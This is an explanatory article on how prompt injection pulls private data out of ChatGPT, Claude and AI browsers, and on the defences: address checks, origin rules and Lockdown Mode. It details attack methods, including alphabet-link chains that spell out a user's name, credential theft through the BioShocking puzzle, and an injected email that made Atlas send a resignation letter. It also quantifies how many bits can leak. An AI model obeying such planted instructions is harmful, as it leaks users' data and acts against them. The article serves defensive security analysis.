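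Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes a way round that check. When a user asked ChatGPT to summarise a web page or PDF, whoever wrote the page or PDF could obtain the user's past chats. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025.

Another attack, ZombieAgent, showed why the match has to be exact. OpenAI had tightened its rules after an earlier attack but still allowed addresses that differed only in their last character, according to the January 2026 news report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI continues*. The security company Radware used such addresses to extract data one character at a time. OpenAI responded by limiting which links from emails ChatGPT would open, accepting those in a well-known public index.

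Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT now resists such attacks well. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested hostile text that reworded a request to send out a secret. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, while a model available to developers through OpenAI's API leaked in up to 100 per cent of trials. The study did not establish whether Safe Url, the model's instructions or something else made the difference. With only 48 trials, ChatGPT's true leak rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

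The same study gives a reason to put such rules in software instead of in the model's instructions. A confidentiality policy that forbade revealing the secret "in any form" cut leaks from 31.9 per cent to zero, but with a version that listed specific forbidden behaviours without that phrase, the leak rate was 48.8 per cent. A developer would have to find the right wording and hope it also covered attacks nobody had tried yet. A separate detector did better, catching every variant in the test with no false alarms. An address check is less sensitive to wording because it gives the same result however persuasive the hostile page is.

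### Claude's rule

Anthropic's rule doesn't need a record of the public web. Claude's web fetch tool checks where an address came from. Paul (2026), in *The Memory Heist*, lists the three kinds of address that the ordinary Claude chatbot would open at the time:

- an address in the user's own message,
- an address that Claude's search tool had returned,
- a link on a page that Claude had already fetched.

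Claude could not open an address it had put together itself. If a hostile page contained instructions to add the user's recent answers to an address and then visit it, the tool would block the visit, even if the model tried to follow them. Willison had admired the design for this reason.

The rule is also much cheaper to copy than OpenAI's. A small company that builds an assistant can track where each address came from, but it probably can't afford to crawl the web.

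Anthropic warned in its developer guide, *Web fetch tool*, that "residual risk" remained despite the rule, and advised against using the tool where Claude handles both sensitive data and text from strangers. Developers worried about leaks could turn the tool off, cap the number of fetches or restrict fetches to known domains.

### How Claude leaked its user's name

Ayush Paul, a software developer, wanted to know whether a web page could extract the information Claude stores about its users. Claude summarises a user's recent conversations every day and adds the summary to each new chat, and it can also search the full history. So when Claude opens a web page in an ordinary chat, it may already have access to details such as where the user lives and works.

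Paul set up a website and asked Claude to open an address on it that contained Paul's name. Claude's tool refused, as Anthropic intended. (An even earlier attempt had failed because Cloudflare had given the site a robots.txt file that turned Claude away.)

Paul got around this by using the permission to follow links. A website's owner decides which links its pages contain, so he gave each page a link for every letter of the alphabet, each leading to another page with the same choices. Claude could then spell out a word by following one link after another, and the site's log recorded every step. The rule allowed this because Claude took each address from a page it had already read instead of composing it.

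Paul still had to get Claude to follow the site's instructions. Simple hostile instructions worked unreliably, so he disguised the site as a coffee shop behind a Cloudflare security check that required AI assistants to identify their users. The pretext was clever because Cloudflare does want websites to be able to tell one assistant user from another. Claude gave the site Paul's name, employer and home city, while its answer in the chat looked normal. The test exposed only Paul's own data, because he ran it on a personal account.

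Anthropic could have seen the attack in its own records, where one question from a user would have produced a long run of requests to a single obscure site. An investigator who visited the site later might see only a coffee shop's web page, because a website can show different pages to assistants and people.

According to Willison, Anthropic closed the hole by stopping the tool from opening links it found in fetched pages, a change that Hackaday's *This Week In Security* also reports. Claude's chatbot now opens only addresses that the user supplied or the search tool returned. Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, so it paid no reward. Anthropic presumably knew that the fix would restrict link-following, which is a large part of browsing.

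### How much a choice can reveal

None of the addresses that Claude opened was suspicious by itself. The information was in which ones it chose.

Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A choice among N equally likely options reveals log2(N) bits. If a page has one link for each letter of the alphabet, Claude's choice can reveal up to log2(26), or about 4.7 bits.

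A series of k choices among N links can reveal up to k × log2(N) bits. Each of Paul's pages had 27 links, one for each letter of the alphabet and one for a hyphen, so the ten choices Claude needed to spell "ayush-paul" could reveal up to 47.5 bits. About 33 bits can distinguish one person from everyone else alive, so in principle seven such choices would be enough.

These are upper limits because names are fairly predictable. After "Elizabet", for example, the next letter reveals almost nothing. But an attacker may want something much shorter than a name. A page with one link for people who have a certain illness and another for everyone else could reveal whether the user has it through a single choice. If a page listed a thousand employers, one choice would carry about 10 bits and could reveal where the user works.

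A series of addresses can therefore be unsafe even if each one is approved. A cap on fetches helps only if the number of links is also small. Five fetches chosen from 26 links can reveal at most 23.5 bits, but five chosen from a thousand can reveal about 50. Anthropic lets developers set a cap but doesn't impose one by default.

The address rules still slow an attacker down considerably. Anthropic's developer tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters. If a hostile page could get Claude to fill 200 of those with freely chosen letters, one request could carry about 940 bits. Sending the same data by choosing among 26 links would take 200 requests. The provider has a record of each request, and each one gives the model another chance to detect the attack.

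OpenAI's rule has the same weakness, which the company's paper acknowledges, according to Embrace The Red. The crawler records addresses whether or not the site's owner is honest, and a site of any size probably has 36 recorded pages, enough to assign one to each letter and digit. The page ChatGPT opens can then reveal one character, or up to 5.2 bits. The user would see no warning, because every address is public. An attacker with thousands of recorded pages could assign a whole word to each.

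Paul's method would not work on ChatGPT without changes, because ten choices among 27 links lead to more than 200 trillion possible pages, and no crawler could have recorded them all. The attacker would have to use a smaller set of pages, some of them repeatedly.

Embrace The Red suggests stopping ChatGPT from repeatedly fetching the same page. OpenAI could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that a second visit never reached the site, or it could refuse to open the same address twice in a session. If ChatGPT could visit each of 36 pages only once, the order of its visits could still reveal up to about 140 bits. If the requests arrived out of order, which Embrace The Red says can happen, the limit would fall to 36 bits. Blocking repeat visits would make a small site much less useful to an attacker, with little inconvenience to users, who rarely need the same page fetched twice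 within minutes. It wouldn't have stopped Paul, because his site offered a new address at every step.

Claude's corrected rule probably leaves a smaller version of the same gap, because Claude still decides which search results to open and an attacker may own several of them.

### Following links in Anthropic's developer tools

Anthropic no longer lets its chatbot open links found on fetched pages, but it still allows this for developers. According to the November 2026 version of *網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's developer guide, the web fetch tool accepts such links by default, though developers can now switch off each source of addresses separately. *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show that Managed Agents, a service for running Claude agents on longer tasks, did not limit web fetch to addresses already seen in the session, including links on fetched pages, until 7 October.

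The different defaults are defensible. An agent that compares public product manuals has no private data to leak and must follow links to do its job, whereas the chatbot has a summary of the user's life in every conversation. But a developer who connects the same agent to customer records has to change the setting, and I expect some will forget or never read that part of the guide.

The rule is also harder to apply in developers' software. Willison (2025) pointed out when the tool launched that many programs paste text from strangers into the user's message. For example, a helpdesk program might include a customer's whole email, and every link in it would then count as coming from the user.

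One such link can't contain secrets its author didn't know. If the assistant opens it, the author learns at most that an assistant has read the email. A long list of links is more dangerous, because the model's choice of which ones to open can reveal secrets.

Other tools can also obscure where an address came from. If a developer lets Claude write and run code, the code can print an address that Claude composed, and by default the web fetch tool accepts it as a result from the developer's tool. Anthropic explains how to exclude such results. The web fetch tool also refuses addresses that seem to contain a password or API key, unless the developer or user supplied the address. This protects some of the most valuable secrets, but not a name or a diagnosis, which look like ordinary words.

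### What users lose

The two rules interrupt different kinds of browsing.

| What the user wants opened | ChatGPT | Claude's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A link the user pasted into the chat | Opens it | Opens it |
| An old public page linked from the page it is reading | Opens it if the crawler has recorded it | Opens it only if the search tool also finds it |
| A page published an hour ago and linked from the page it is reading | Warns the user or looks elsewhere | Opens it only if the search tool also finds it |
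| The results of a form, such as train times for a certain day | Usually warns the user or looks elsewhere | Refuses in most cases |
| A personal link in an email, such as one for tracking a parcel | Warns the user or looks elsewhere | Refuses until the user pastes it in |

Suppose the town council's page about road closures links to a map that the council uploaded this morning. OpenAI's crawler may not have recorded the map yet, so ChatGPT may have to ask the user before opening it. Claude can't follow the link. It can search for the map, but a new file on a small town's website may not appear in the results. If it doesn't, the user has to copy the link into the chat. This takes a few seconds per map, so it becomes tiresome when there are twenty.

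Claude's restriction matters most for research. Someone checking a claim in a news article may need to go from the article to a press release and then to the original study. ChatGPT can often do this without help, because established pages are likely to be in the crawler's records. Claude has to find each document again through its search tool, and might find a different version.

Web forms are difficult for both assistants. When a traveller looks up trains from Leeds to York on Friday, many websites put the cities and date in the address of the results page. An assistant that filled in the form would be creating a new address from what the user had told it, which the rules are meant to prevent. The software can't determine that the traveller is happy to share these details with a railway company but not with a coffee shop.

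Personalised links cause a similar problem. The address of a parcel-tracking page contains a code for one customer, so it shouldn't be in any public index. ChatGPT can show the user the address and ask whether to open it. That is reasonable for one parcel, but users would soon ignore frequent warnings.

Some of these drawbacks would be smaller if a provider asked the user about a website once per task instead of once per address. A traveller could allow the assistant to use the railway's site for ten minutes, and it could fill in as many forms there as it needed. But this would bring back the weakness of approved domains, since the site might forward data or host other people's pages. The compromise seems fair for a well-known railway company but poor for a site the user has never heard of.

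### What a public page can still do

The address rules don't check whether a page is true. OpenAI says its check doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. If somebody altered the council's page to say that a closed bridge was open, ChatGPT could still open the page, because its address would be the same, and send the driver the wrong way. A fake support page could get an assistant to recommend a fraudster's phone number, and the fraudster could then get private data directly from the user who called.

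The rules also don't make the model harder to fool. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack in which an email about a company restructuring told the assistant it was authorised to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for research on that day's emails. OpenAI compares an assistant to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie successfully, so it limits how much the worker can give away. Safe Url is a similar limit, but it covers only one way the assistant can give data away.

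A provider also has to apply the check everywhere an address might load. PromptArmor's *openai api logs unpatched data exfiltration* describes a program built on OpenAI's API to check customers' identities. The program blocked a suspicious answer from appearing on its own screen. But when somebody opened the answer in OpenAI's log viewer, the viewer loaded an image from the attacker's site, and its request carried the customer's passport and financial details. The person most likely to open that log is someone investigating the block.

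Embrace The Red warns that Safe Url could have similar gaps, because not every developer at OpenAI may know the check exists. A company can avoid this by sending all its products' outgoing requests through one service that applies the check, though it would still have to find the older products that don't use that service.

### When the user is the intruder

Both rules let the assistant open addresses that the user supplies. A hostile page can't exploit this against an honest user, because it can't type into the chat. But neither rule would stop the relay through Copilot and Grok, because the "user" there was a program on an infected computer, and it supplied the intruder's address.

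The rules don't stop the relay because they are meant to keep a user's data from going somewhere the user didn't choose, and in the relay the user chose the destination. The person who needs protection is the computer's owner, who isn't part of the conversation.

An attacker can also supply text that appears to come from the user. In two of the attacks on Copilot, the victim clicked a link that filled in a request on their behalf. If ChatGPT or Claude treated an address in such a request as the user's own, the address would pass the check. The attacker would have written it before seeing any private data, so opening a single address would reveal little. But if the request contained several addresses, the attacker could again learn something about the private data from which one the assistant opened.

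OpenAI could remove the exception for addresses that users type and let ChatGPT open only those its crawler has recorded. An intruder could then no longer send data in a newly composed address. The intruder could still send data through visits to recorded pages, but with 36 pages to choose from, each visit would carry only about five bits, and a random 12-character password would take around 16 visits. This would make it much harder to steal files but not to pass on a short command, which only requires the assistant to read one page. Users could also no longer paste in a link to a page the crawler hasn't recorded yet, such as this morning's school newsletter, and most would notice the loss within a week.

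Account controls suit this problem better because they apply to the user rather than the address. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced profiles that let a company that resells access to Claude identify which customer made each request. If one customer turns out to be an intruder, Anthropic can ban that customer without cutting off the whole company. This works only if the reseller reports its customers accurately, and a reseller that lets people use Claude without an account has little to report.

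## AI browsers: assistants acting inside a user's logged-in sessions

The address rules in ChatGPT and Claude make it harder for a hostile page to get private data out through a web address. In an AI browser, the assistant can also type into forms, post comments and send email from the user's own accounts, so a page that misleads it can do much more damage. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are browsers with built-in assistants. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is an extension that adds the assistant to Google's browser. Google has put Gemini into Chrome, and Microsoft has put Copilot into Edge.

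When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests to identify the user. The assistant works inside the same browser, so its requests include the same cookies. If the user is logged in to their email and their bank, the assistant can use both without knowing a password. Many people want this access. The University of Washington gives the example of an assistant that helps plan a holiday by looking up routes and restaurants, making the reservations and adding them to the user's calendar. An assistant that only fetches public pages from its provider's servers could look up the routes and restaurants but couldn't make the reservations.

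### A complete record that names the wrong person

Unlike the signed-out relay through Copilot and Grok, which left investigators with too few records, an AI browser leaves plenty, but those records can lead investigators to the wrong person.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which an attacker sent the user an email containing instructions for Atlas. The user later asked Atlas to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing this, Atlas read the attacker's email, followed the instructions and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

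If this had happened at a real company, the email service would have accurately recorded a message from the employee's account, sent from the employee's usual computer and IP address, in a session the employee had opened with the right password. Investigators often look for a stolen password by checking for logins from unfamiliar places, but they would have found none because nobody stole the password. A second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, wouldn't have helped because the employee had already completed it. The employer's network team would have seen a laptop connecting to the company's email, and monitoring software on the laptop would probably have identified only the browser.

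The evidence that would clear the employee is elsewhere. The hostile email may still be in the inbox, and the provider may have a record of what the assistant read before it acted. The assistant's chat history could also help, but not every product saves it to the user's account. Claude in Chrome did not appear to save it when researchers checked in early 2026.

A bank or shop that receives a strange order has none of this evidence. It would have to ask the customer or the customer's AI provider, and a dishonest customer could also blame the browser. If AI browsers labelled the assistant's clicks, a website could tell them from the user's own, but it still couldn't tell whether the user or a hostile page had prompted them.

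### What the same-origin policy protects

Web pages contain scripts, small programs that run in the visitor's browser. Since anyone can publish a page, browsers need to stop a stranger's script from reading the visitor's email in another tab. They have done this since 1995 with the same-origin policy.

An origin consists of a site's protocol (encrypted or unencrypted), its host name and its port, a number that identifies a service on a server. Two pages on the same site normally share an origin, but the encrypted and unencrypted versions of a page have different origins, as do versions of a site's name with and without "www". The browser labels each script and each piece of data with its origin, and lets a script read data only if the labels match. The rule also covers frames, which are pages embedded inside other pages, so an advertisement in a frame from another origin can't read the email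 displayed around it.

The same-origin policy restricts only scripts. A user can copy an account number from a bank's page and paste it into a tax form on another site, and the browser treats this as intentional. An assistant can do the same on the user's behalf by reading the bank's page, keeping the contents in its working history, and later typing them into a different site. No script has read data across sites, so the browser doesn't block the transfer.

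Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, compare hostile text on the second site to a script that runs on the assistant. They also describe a leak that involves no attacker. A user asks the assistant to summarise a page and write the summary in a text box on that page. The page contains a frame from another site, and the assistant summarises everything it can see, so the frame's contents end up in the text box. To measure both kinds of leak, they built a benchmark from ten categories of page that hold private data and five categories that might receive it. They tested five AI browsers and six language models and found leaks throughout.

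### Seven browsers at the University of Washington

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026) examined seven AI browsers in January and February 2026 and presented the results that April. They put harmless test pages on two domains and tested by hand what each assistant would read and do. In one test, they told the assistant to do whatever the page instructed, as a rough stand-in for prompt injection.

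| Assistant | Read frames from other sites | Typed text when the user asked | Typed text when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode off | No | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in its Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
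| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

An attack needs an assistant that can read another site's data and act on it, and four of the seven browsers had both abilities. The researchers completed the attack on Atlas in Agent Mode, where the assistant clicks and types. In one version, a page stole the contents of a frame from another site, and in the other, the frame stole the contents of the page around it. The second version seems more worrying, because many sites refuse to let other sites embed their private pages, but a great many embed other companies' advertisements.

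Claude, Gemini and Comet ignored the page's instructions because of their training. All three could type text when the user asked, so a more persuasive page might have succeeded. Firefox is safer because its assistant receives the page's text, excluding any frames, only when the user presses a button to summarise it. That protection doesn't depend on how well the model resists manipulation, but it comes with an assistant that can't book anything for the user.

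Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude in Chrome would read out a password that the page displayed as dots. Claude in Chrome could also run its own code inside any page, including a frame from another site, because its extension has permission to work on every website. Copilot in Edge restricted access to frames but freely read other open tabs.

Memory can also carry data between sites. Each test page named a different animal that a fictional person, Alice, liked, and near the end of the experiments Comet correctly listed animals from several pages. This would be convenient for someone comparing hotels, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe how it could go wrong even when a page contains no hidden instructions. A user visits a fake bank page that gives a false phone number. The assistant may recognise the page as fake at the time, but retain the number without its source and offer it weeks later when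 the user asks how to call the bank.

The researchers gave the companies more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers call thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. Anthropic and Firefox didn't reply. According to the paper, Perplexity didn't reply either, but the university's later announcement says that Perplexity declined.

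OpenAI's objection is reasonable, because a study that asks an assistant to obey a page doesn't measure how often a hostile page would succeed by itself. But OpenAI's own testers had found injections that worked on Atlas only weeks before these experiments. The study shows what an attacker could reach with a working injection, which hardly depends on who supplies it. Microsoft's gifts paid for part of the research, and its browser came out among the more cautious, but the researchers published their test pages, so a competitor could check. They advise avoiding AI browsers for now.

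### BioShocking

LayerX, a company that sells browser security, tested an injection on six assistants. It built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and asked each assistant to solve it. The last step sent the assistant to a page that redirected to the user's work account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and told it to copy the login credentials it found there. All six copied the credentials and gave them to the puzzle's owner. LayerX named the attack BioShocking, after a video game whose hero is conditioned to obey a phrase.

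The six were Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome and three smaller browsers, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. According to LayerX, the puzzle led each assistant to treat the task as a game where the usual rules didn't apply. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison page that asked for the credentials without a puzzle, which would have shown how much the game contributed.

The same-origin policy would have stopped an ordinary script on the puzzle page from reading the GitHub account. GitHub's log would show only an employee's browser opening a file that the employee was allowed to read.

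The credentials were a harmless text file in a controlled test. The attack worked on all six products, but LayerX doesn't say how many times it tried each one, so the attack's reliability is unknown. The user also had to ask the assistant to play a stranger's game, which is less common than asking for a summary.

The products may have changed too. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the work in June 2026, but LayerX had sent its findings to five of the six companies in October 2025 and to the sixth, Anthropic, in January 2026. LayerX says that OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting, the three smaller companies never answered, and Anthropic's patch failed.

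LayerX wants assistants to ask before they read anything in a logged-in account. Most users would be suspicious if an assistant asked to copy data from GitHub in the middle of a number puzzle. But reading logged-in pages is much of what people want an AI browser for, and someone who asks for a summary of the morning's email would have to approve what they had just requested. LayerX also suggests letting users limit what the assistant can reach during a session.

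### BragJack

BragJack lets an attacker take control of a browser's AI features without fooling the model. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) describes how the company Forever Security did this with a single browser extension in five products: Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome.

Each product has a component inside the browser that can see pages and take actions, and a model on the provider's servers that directs it. The browser component accepts commands only from one trusted web page that belongs to the provider. Many extensions, such as ad blockers, have permission to change web pages, though they aren't supposed to control the browser. Forever Security's extension used that permission and one other common one to alter the trusted page, then sent commands through it as if they came from the provider. Better training against prompt injection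 wouldn't help, because the commands didn't come from the model reading a hostile page.

The extension's access varied by browser. In Chrome, it could read files on the computer and switch on the camera and microphone. In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, it could direct the assistant but not read local files. Comet was the worst case because the extension could direct the assistant, read local files and list the sites the user had visited.

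All of this requires the victim to have installed the attacker's extension. An extension that can change web pages can already do a lot of harm on those pages, so the most serious additions are access to files and the camera. Employers can limit the risk fairly easily by allowing staff to install only approved extensions. Employees would lose some useful extensions, but they could keep browsing.

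Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and the US agency CISA rated it 8.8 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the one in Edge in July, with a rating of 4.2. The other three flaws have no public identifier, and the evidence for them is Forever Security's own account, but the makers of the affected products paid for the reports. Perplexity paid $7,000, as much as Google, while Opera paid $900 and Anthropic $600. Nobody reported seeing the attack outside a demonstration.

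### How OpenAI trains Atlas to resist

OpenAI found the resignation attack with an automated attacker, a language model it trained to write prompt injections. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model's attempts are scored and it becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. Before settling on an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which predicts how the Atlas assistant would behave and returns the simulated assistant's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again, several times if necessary.

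OpenAI's own attacker has an advantage over criminals because it can see the assistant's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. The attacker has found attacks that lead the assistant through tens or even hundreds of steps, including approaches that OpenAI's human testers had missed. OpenAI then trains new versions of the assistant to ignore the attacks that worked, and uses records of them to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions the model receives. By December 2025, all Atlas users had a version trained this way.

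The method makes sense because a defender who finds an attack first can quietly fix the vulnerability. Its weakness is that the automated attacker may keep finding the kinds of attacks it has learned to find and miss others that a person would think of. OpenAI's article doesn't give success rates from before and after the retraining, so it is hard to judge how much the method helped.

Atlas also asks for confirmation before important actions, such as buying something or sending an email. OpenAI advises users to read these requests carefully, give the assistant narrow tasks, and keep it logged out of websites when a task doesn't need an account. Keeping it logged out is probably the most effective of these measures, but it also prevents the assistant from acting inside the user's logged-in sessions, which is what distinguishes an AI browser from an ordinary assistant.

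OpenAI writes that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved. One objection is that this comparison can shift the burden to users, since people usually tell each other to watch out for scams. The target of a scam can at least see the message and question it, but the user of an AI browser may never see the text that misled the assistant, so a warning to be careful is of little use except when a confirmation box appears.

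OpenAI doesn't leave everything to users, and most of its article is about its own work. But users can stop reading confirmation requests, just as they can stop reading ChatGPT's warnings about links. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier studies of security warnings that support this.

### How low success rates add up

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports attack success rates from a test with 129 browsing scenarios, each containing an attack written by professional testers. The attacker got ten attempts per scenario. Anthropic ran the models in Cowork, its product for office tasks, first without safeguards and then with auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode checks incoming content for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

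| Model, with extended thinking | Successful attempts without safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without safeguards | The same, with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's overall chance of success, even when each attempt is unlikely to work. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 1 per cent per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

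Some scenarios are much easier to exploit than others, so attempts aren't independent. If they were, Opus 5's failure rate of 3.7 per cent per attempt would let an attacker break about 31 per cent of the scenarios in ten tries. The attacker broke 8.5 per cent. Opus 5's failures were concentrated in 11 scenarios, where the attack worked more than four times in ten on average. Sonnet 5's failures were more scattered, and its result is close to what independent attempts would produce. So although Opus 5 failed four times as often per attempt, the two models were vulnerable in nearly the same number of scenarios. Someone choosing between them should probably care more about the number of vulnerable scenarios, since an attacker who finds a weak spot can keep using it.

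A separate test by the security company Gray Swan covers coding, computer use and other tools. An attack's chance of success against Opus 5 rose from 0.2 per cent on one attempt to 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in the comparison, it rose from 3.1 to 20.0 per cent. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour Claude.

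Attack success rates have fallen quickly. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, an attacker targeting Claude Opus 4.6 through a computer's screen succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 per cent with 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1 per cent. By July, 200 attempts on each of 14 computer tasks succeeded against Opus 5 on only one task, with or without safeguards.

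The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on auto mode's zero, though the article makes clear that the result depends on auto mode. No successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but it can't rule out a small remaining risk. If attacks could still succeed in 1 per cent of scenarios like these, a test of this size would find none about 27 per cent of the time. The table also doesn't count legitimate actions that auto mode blocked, so it doesn't show how much the safeguard hinders users.

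Anthropic notes that real-world attackers rarely get so many attempts at one target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points hold for an attack on a particular person, but an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can put the same text on a popular page and make one attempt on each visitor. If 100,000 people's assistants read the page and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the attacker gets about 100 victims, none of whom saw a failed attempt beforehand.

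Anthropic has released newer models since July. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for the November release, which also covers prompt injection. The newer models may do better or worse than the July figures, since Mythos 5 was more capable than Opus 5 but did far worse without safeguards.

### Limiting which sites the assistant may touch

A browser can also limit what the assistant can reach, so that a successful injection does less harm. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design for Gemini. For each task, Chrome keeps one list of origins that the assistant may read and another of origins where it may also click and type. If a user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could go on the first list and the supermarket's site on the second. A hostile recipe then couldn't send the assistant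 to the user's bank. Chrome also keeps the model from seeing frames that belong to unrelated sites, including advertisements.

Before the assistant visits a new site, a separate model checks whether the site is relevant to the user's request. This model isn't given the text of web pages, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly. A similar model checks each proposed action against the user's goal. Chrome adds some fixed rules, including one that limits model-generated URLs to known public ones, much as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. Chrome also asks the user for permission before the assistant opens banking or medical sites on a set list, or signs in with a saved password.

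These limits might well have stopped BioShocking, because solving a number puzzle gives an assistant no obvious reason to open a work account on GitHub. But they depend heavily on how the browser judges relevance, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how well that judgement resists a malicious page. Google started with a simpler version, which tracked only the sites where the assistant could both read and act. When the researchers tested Chrome about two months later, Gemini still read frames from other sites. The simpler version may explain this, or Chrome may not have applied the limits to the page summaries the researchers requested.

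How much the limit on sites hinders users depends on the task. Buying groceries from a named supermarket needs two or three sites. Finding the cheapest washing machine might need thirty, and nobody can list them in advance. The more readily Chrome approves new sites, the less the limit protects users, but with strict approval the assistant will miss some of the shops.

Wang and colleagues propose SOPGuard, which applies the same-origin policy to the assistant itself. It labels everything the assistant reads with its origin and keeps the labels attached when the assistant summarises or rewrites the text. If the assistant then tries to type that text into a site with a different origin, SOPGuard stops and prompts the user. In an open-source AI browser, it reduced leaks on the researchers' benchmark to zero and added 2 to 6 per cent to the running time, while the assistant completed about as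 many tasks as before.

The security company Trail of Bits favours this general approach. Its main recommendation to developers in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) is to extend the same-origin policy to AI agents. The post doesn't name the products the company tested, because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure.

*SPIDES* (2026), a paper on controlling what browser agents do with information, argues that origin is the wrong thing to check first. Many harmless tasks move data between sites. Under SOPGuard, a traveller who wants the assistant to copy dates from an email into a hotel's booking form would have to approve the transfer. Other transfers are harmful even though they stay within one site. In one of the paper's tests, a direct message on a social network tells the assistant to copy the user's private recovery email address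 into their public profile. The address and the profile are on the same origin, so a rule that compares origins would allow the transfer.

Email has the same problem. The attacker's message, the user's private correspondence and the button that sends a reply can all be on one site, and the assistant needs to use that site to write an out-of-office reply. Limiting the assistant to that site wouldn't have prevented the resignation letter. Chrome and Atlas both try to ask the user before sending a message, but that only helps if the user reads the message before approving it.

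## Lockdown Mode: security by switching off live browsing

Chrome's lists of sites and ChatGPT's address check limit the harm a hostile page can do while letting an assistant keep browsing. OpenAI also offers a more restrictive setting, Lockdown Mode, which turns live browsing off. OpenAI announced it on 13 February 2026 for organisations using ChatGPT Enterprise or the versions for education and healthcare. On 4 June it began extending the setting to personal accounts, including free ones, and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions.

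### What the setting turns off

A table in OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the features that the setting disables or limits, and how an attacker who had misled ChatGPT might otherwise use each one to get data out.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | How data could otherwise leave |
|---|---|---|
| Live browsing | Cached content only | In the address of a page |
| Images from the web | ChatGPT may not retrieve or show them | In the address of an image |
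| Deep Research | Off | In page addresses and search queries during a long task |
| Agent Mode | Off | In a form, comment or message |
| Network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Users can't approve it | In anything the code sends to a server |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off | In the address of a file |

Users can still upload their own files, generate pictures and share conversations. Someone who mostly asks ChatGPT to explain contracts or tidy up spreadsheets might hardly notice the difference.

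### Why reading a stored page sends nothing out

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), browsing in Lockdown Mode uses only cached content, so "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network". If a page isn't cached, ChatGPT can't fetch it from the live web, so a URL containing someone's private data never reaches an attacker's server.

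Cached content also closes a gap in ChatGPT's ordinary address check, which lets a site's owner learn a little from which page ChatGPT visits. If ChatGPT reads stored copies instead, the owner can't see which one it chose. (This assumes that a user's request never prompts OpenAI's crawler to visit the page soon afterwards, because that visit would itself be a signal.)

A cached page can still contain hostile instructions, and caching can prolong an attack. If a town council deletes a hostile comment from its website in the afternoon, a copy saved that morning may still contain it.

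The attacker does lose some flexibility. In Reprompt, the attack on Microsoft's consumer Copilot, the researchers' server could adapt each instruction to the assistant's previous answer. With a stored page, the attacker has to write everything before the crawler arrives, and can't tell from the site's log whether anyone's assistant has read the page.

### Blocking a request and training a model to refuse

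OpenAI describes these restrictions as deterministic, meaning that the same situation always produces the same result. When Lockdown Mode is on, the software blocks ChatGPT from opening live pages, however persuasive the attacker's wording is.

A model trained to refuse hostile instructions has to read them and recognize that they are hostile. It may resist an attack 99 times and fail on the hundredth, or resist every known attack and fail against a new one. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, likes Lockdown Mode mainly because its restrictions don't rely on an AI system that an attacker could fool.

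Willison also argues that stopping data from leaving usually limits users less than keeping private data or hostile text away from the assistant. That seems right for someone who wants help with confidential files, but someone researching a public subject may do better to keep private data out of the chat and leave live browsing on.

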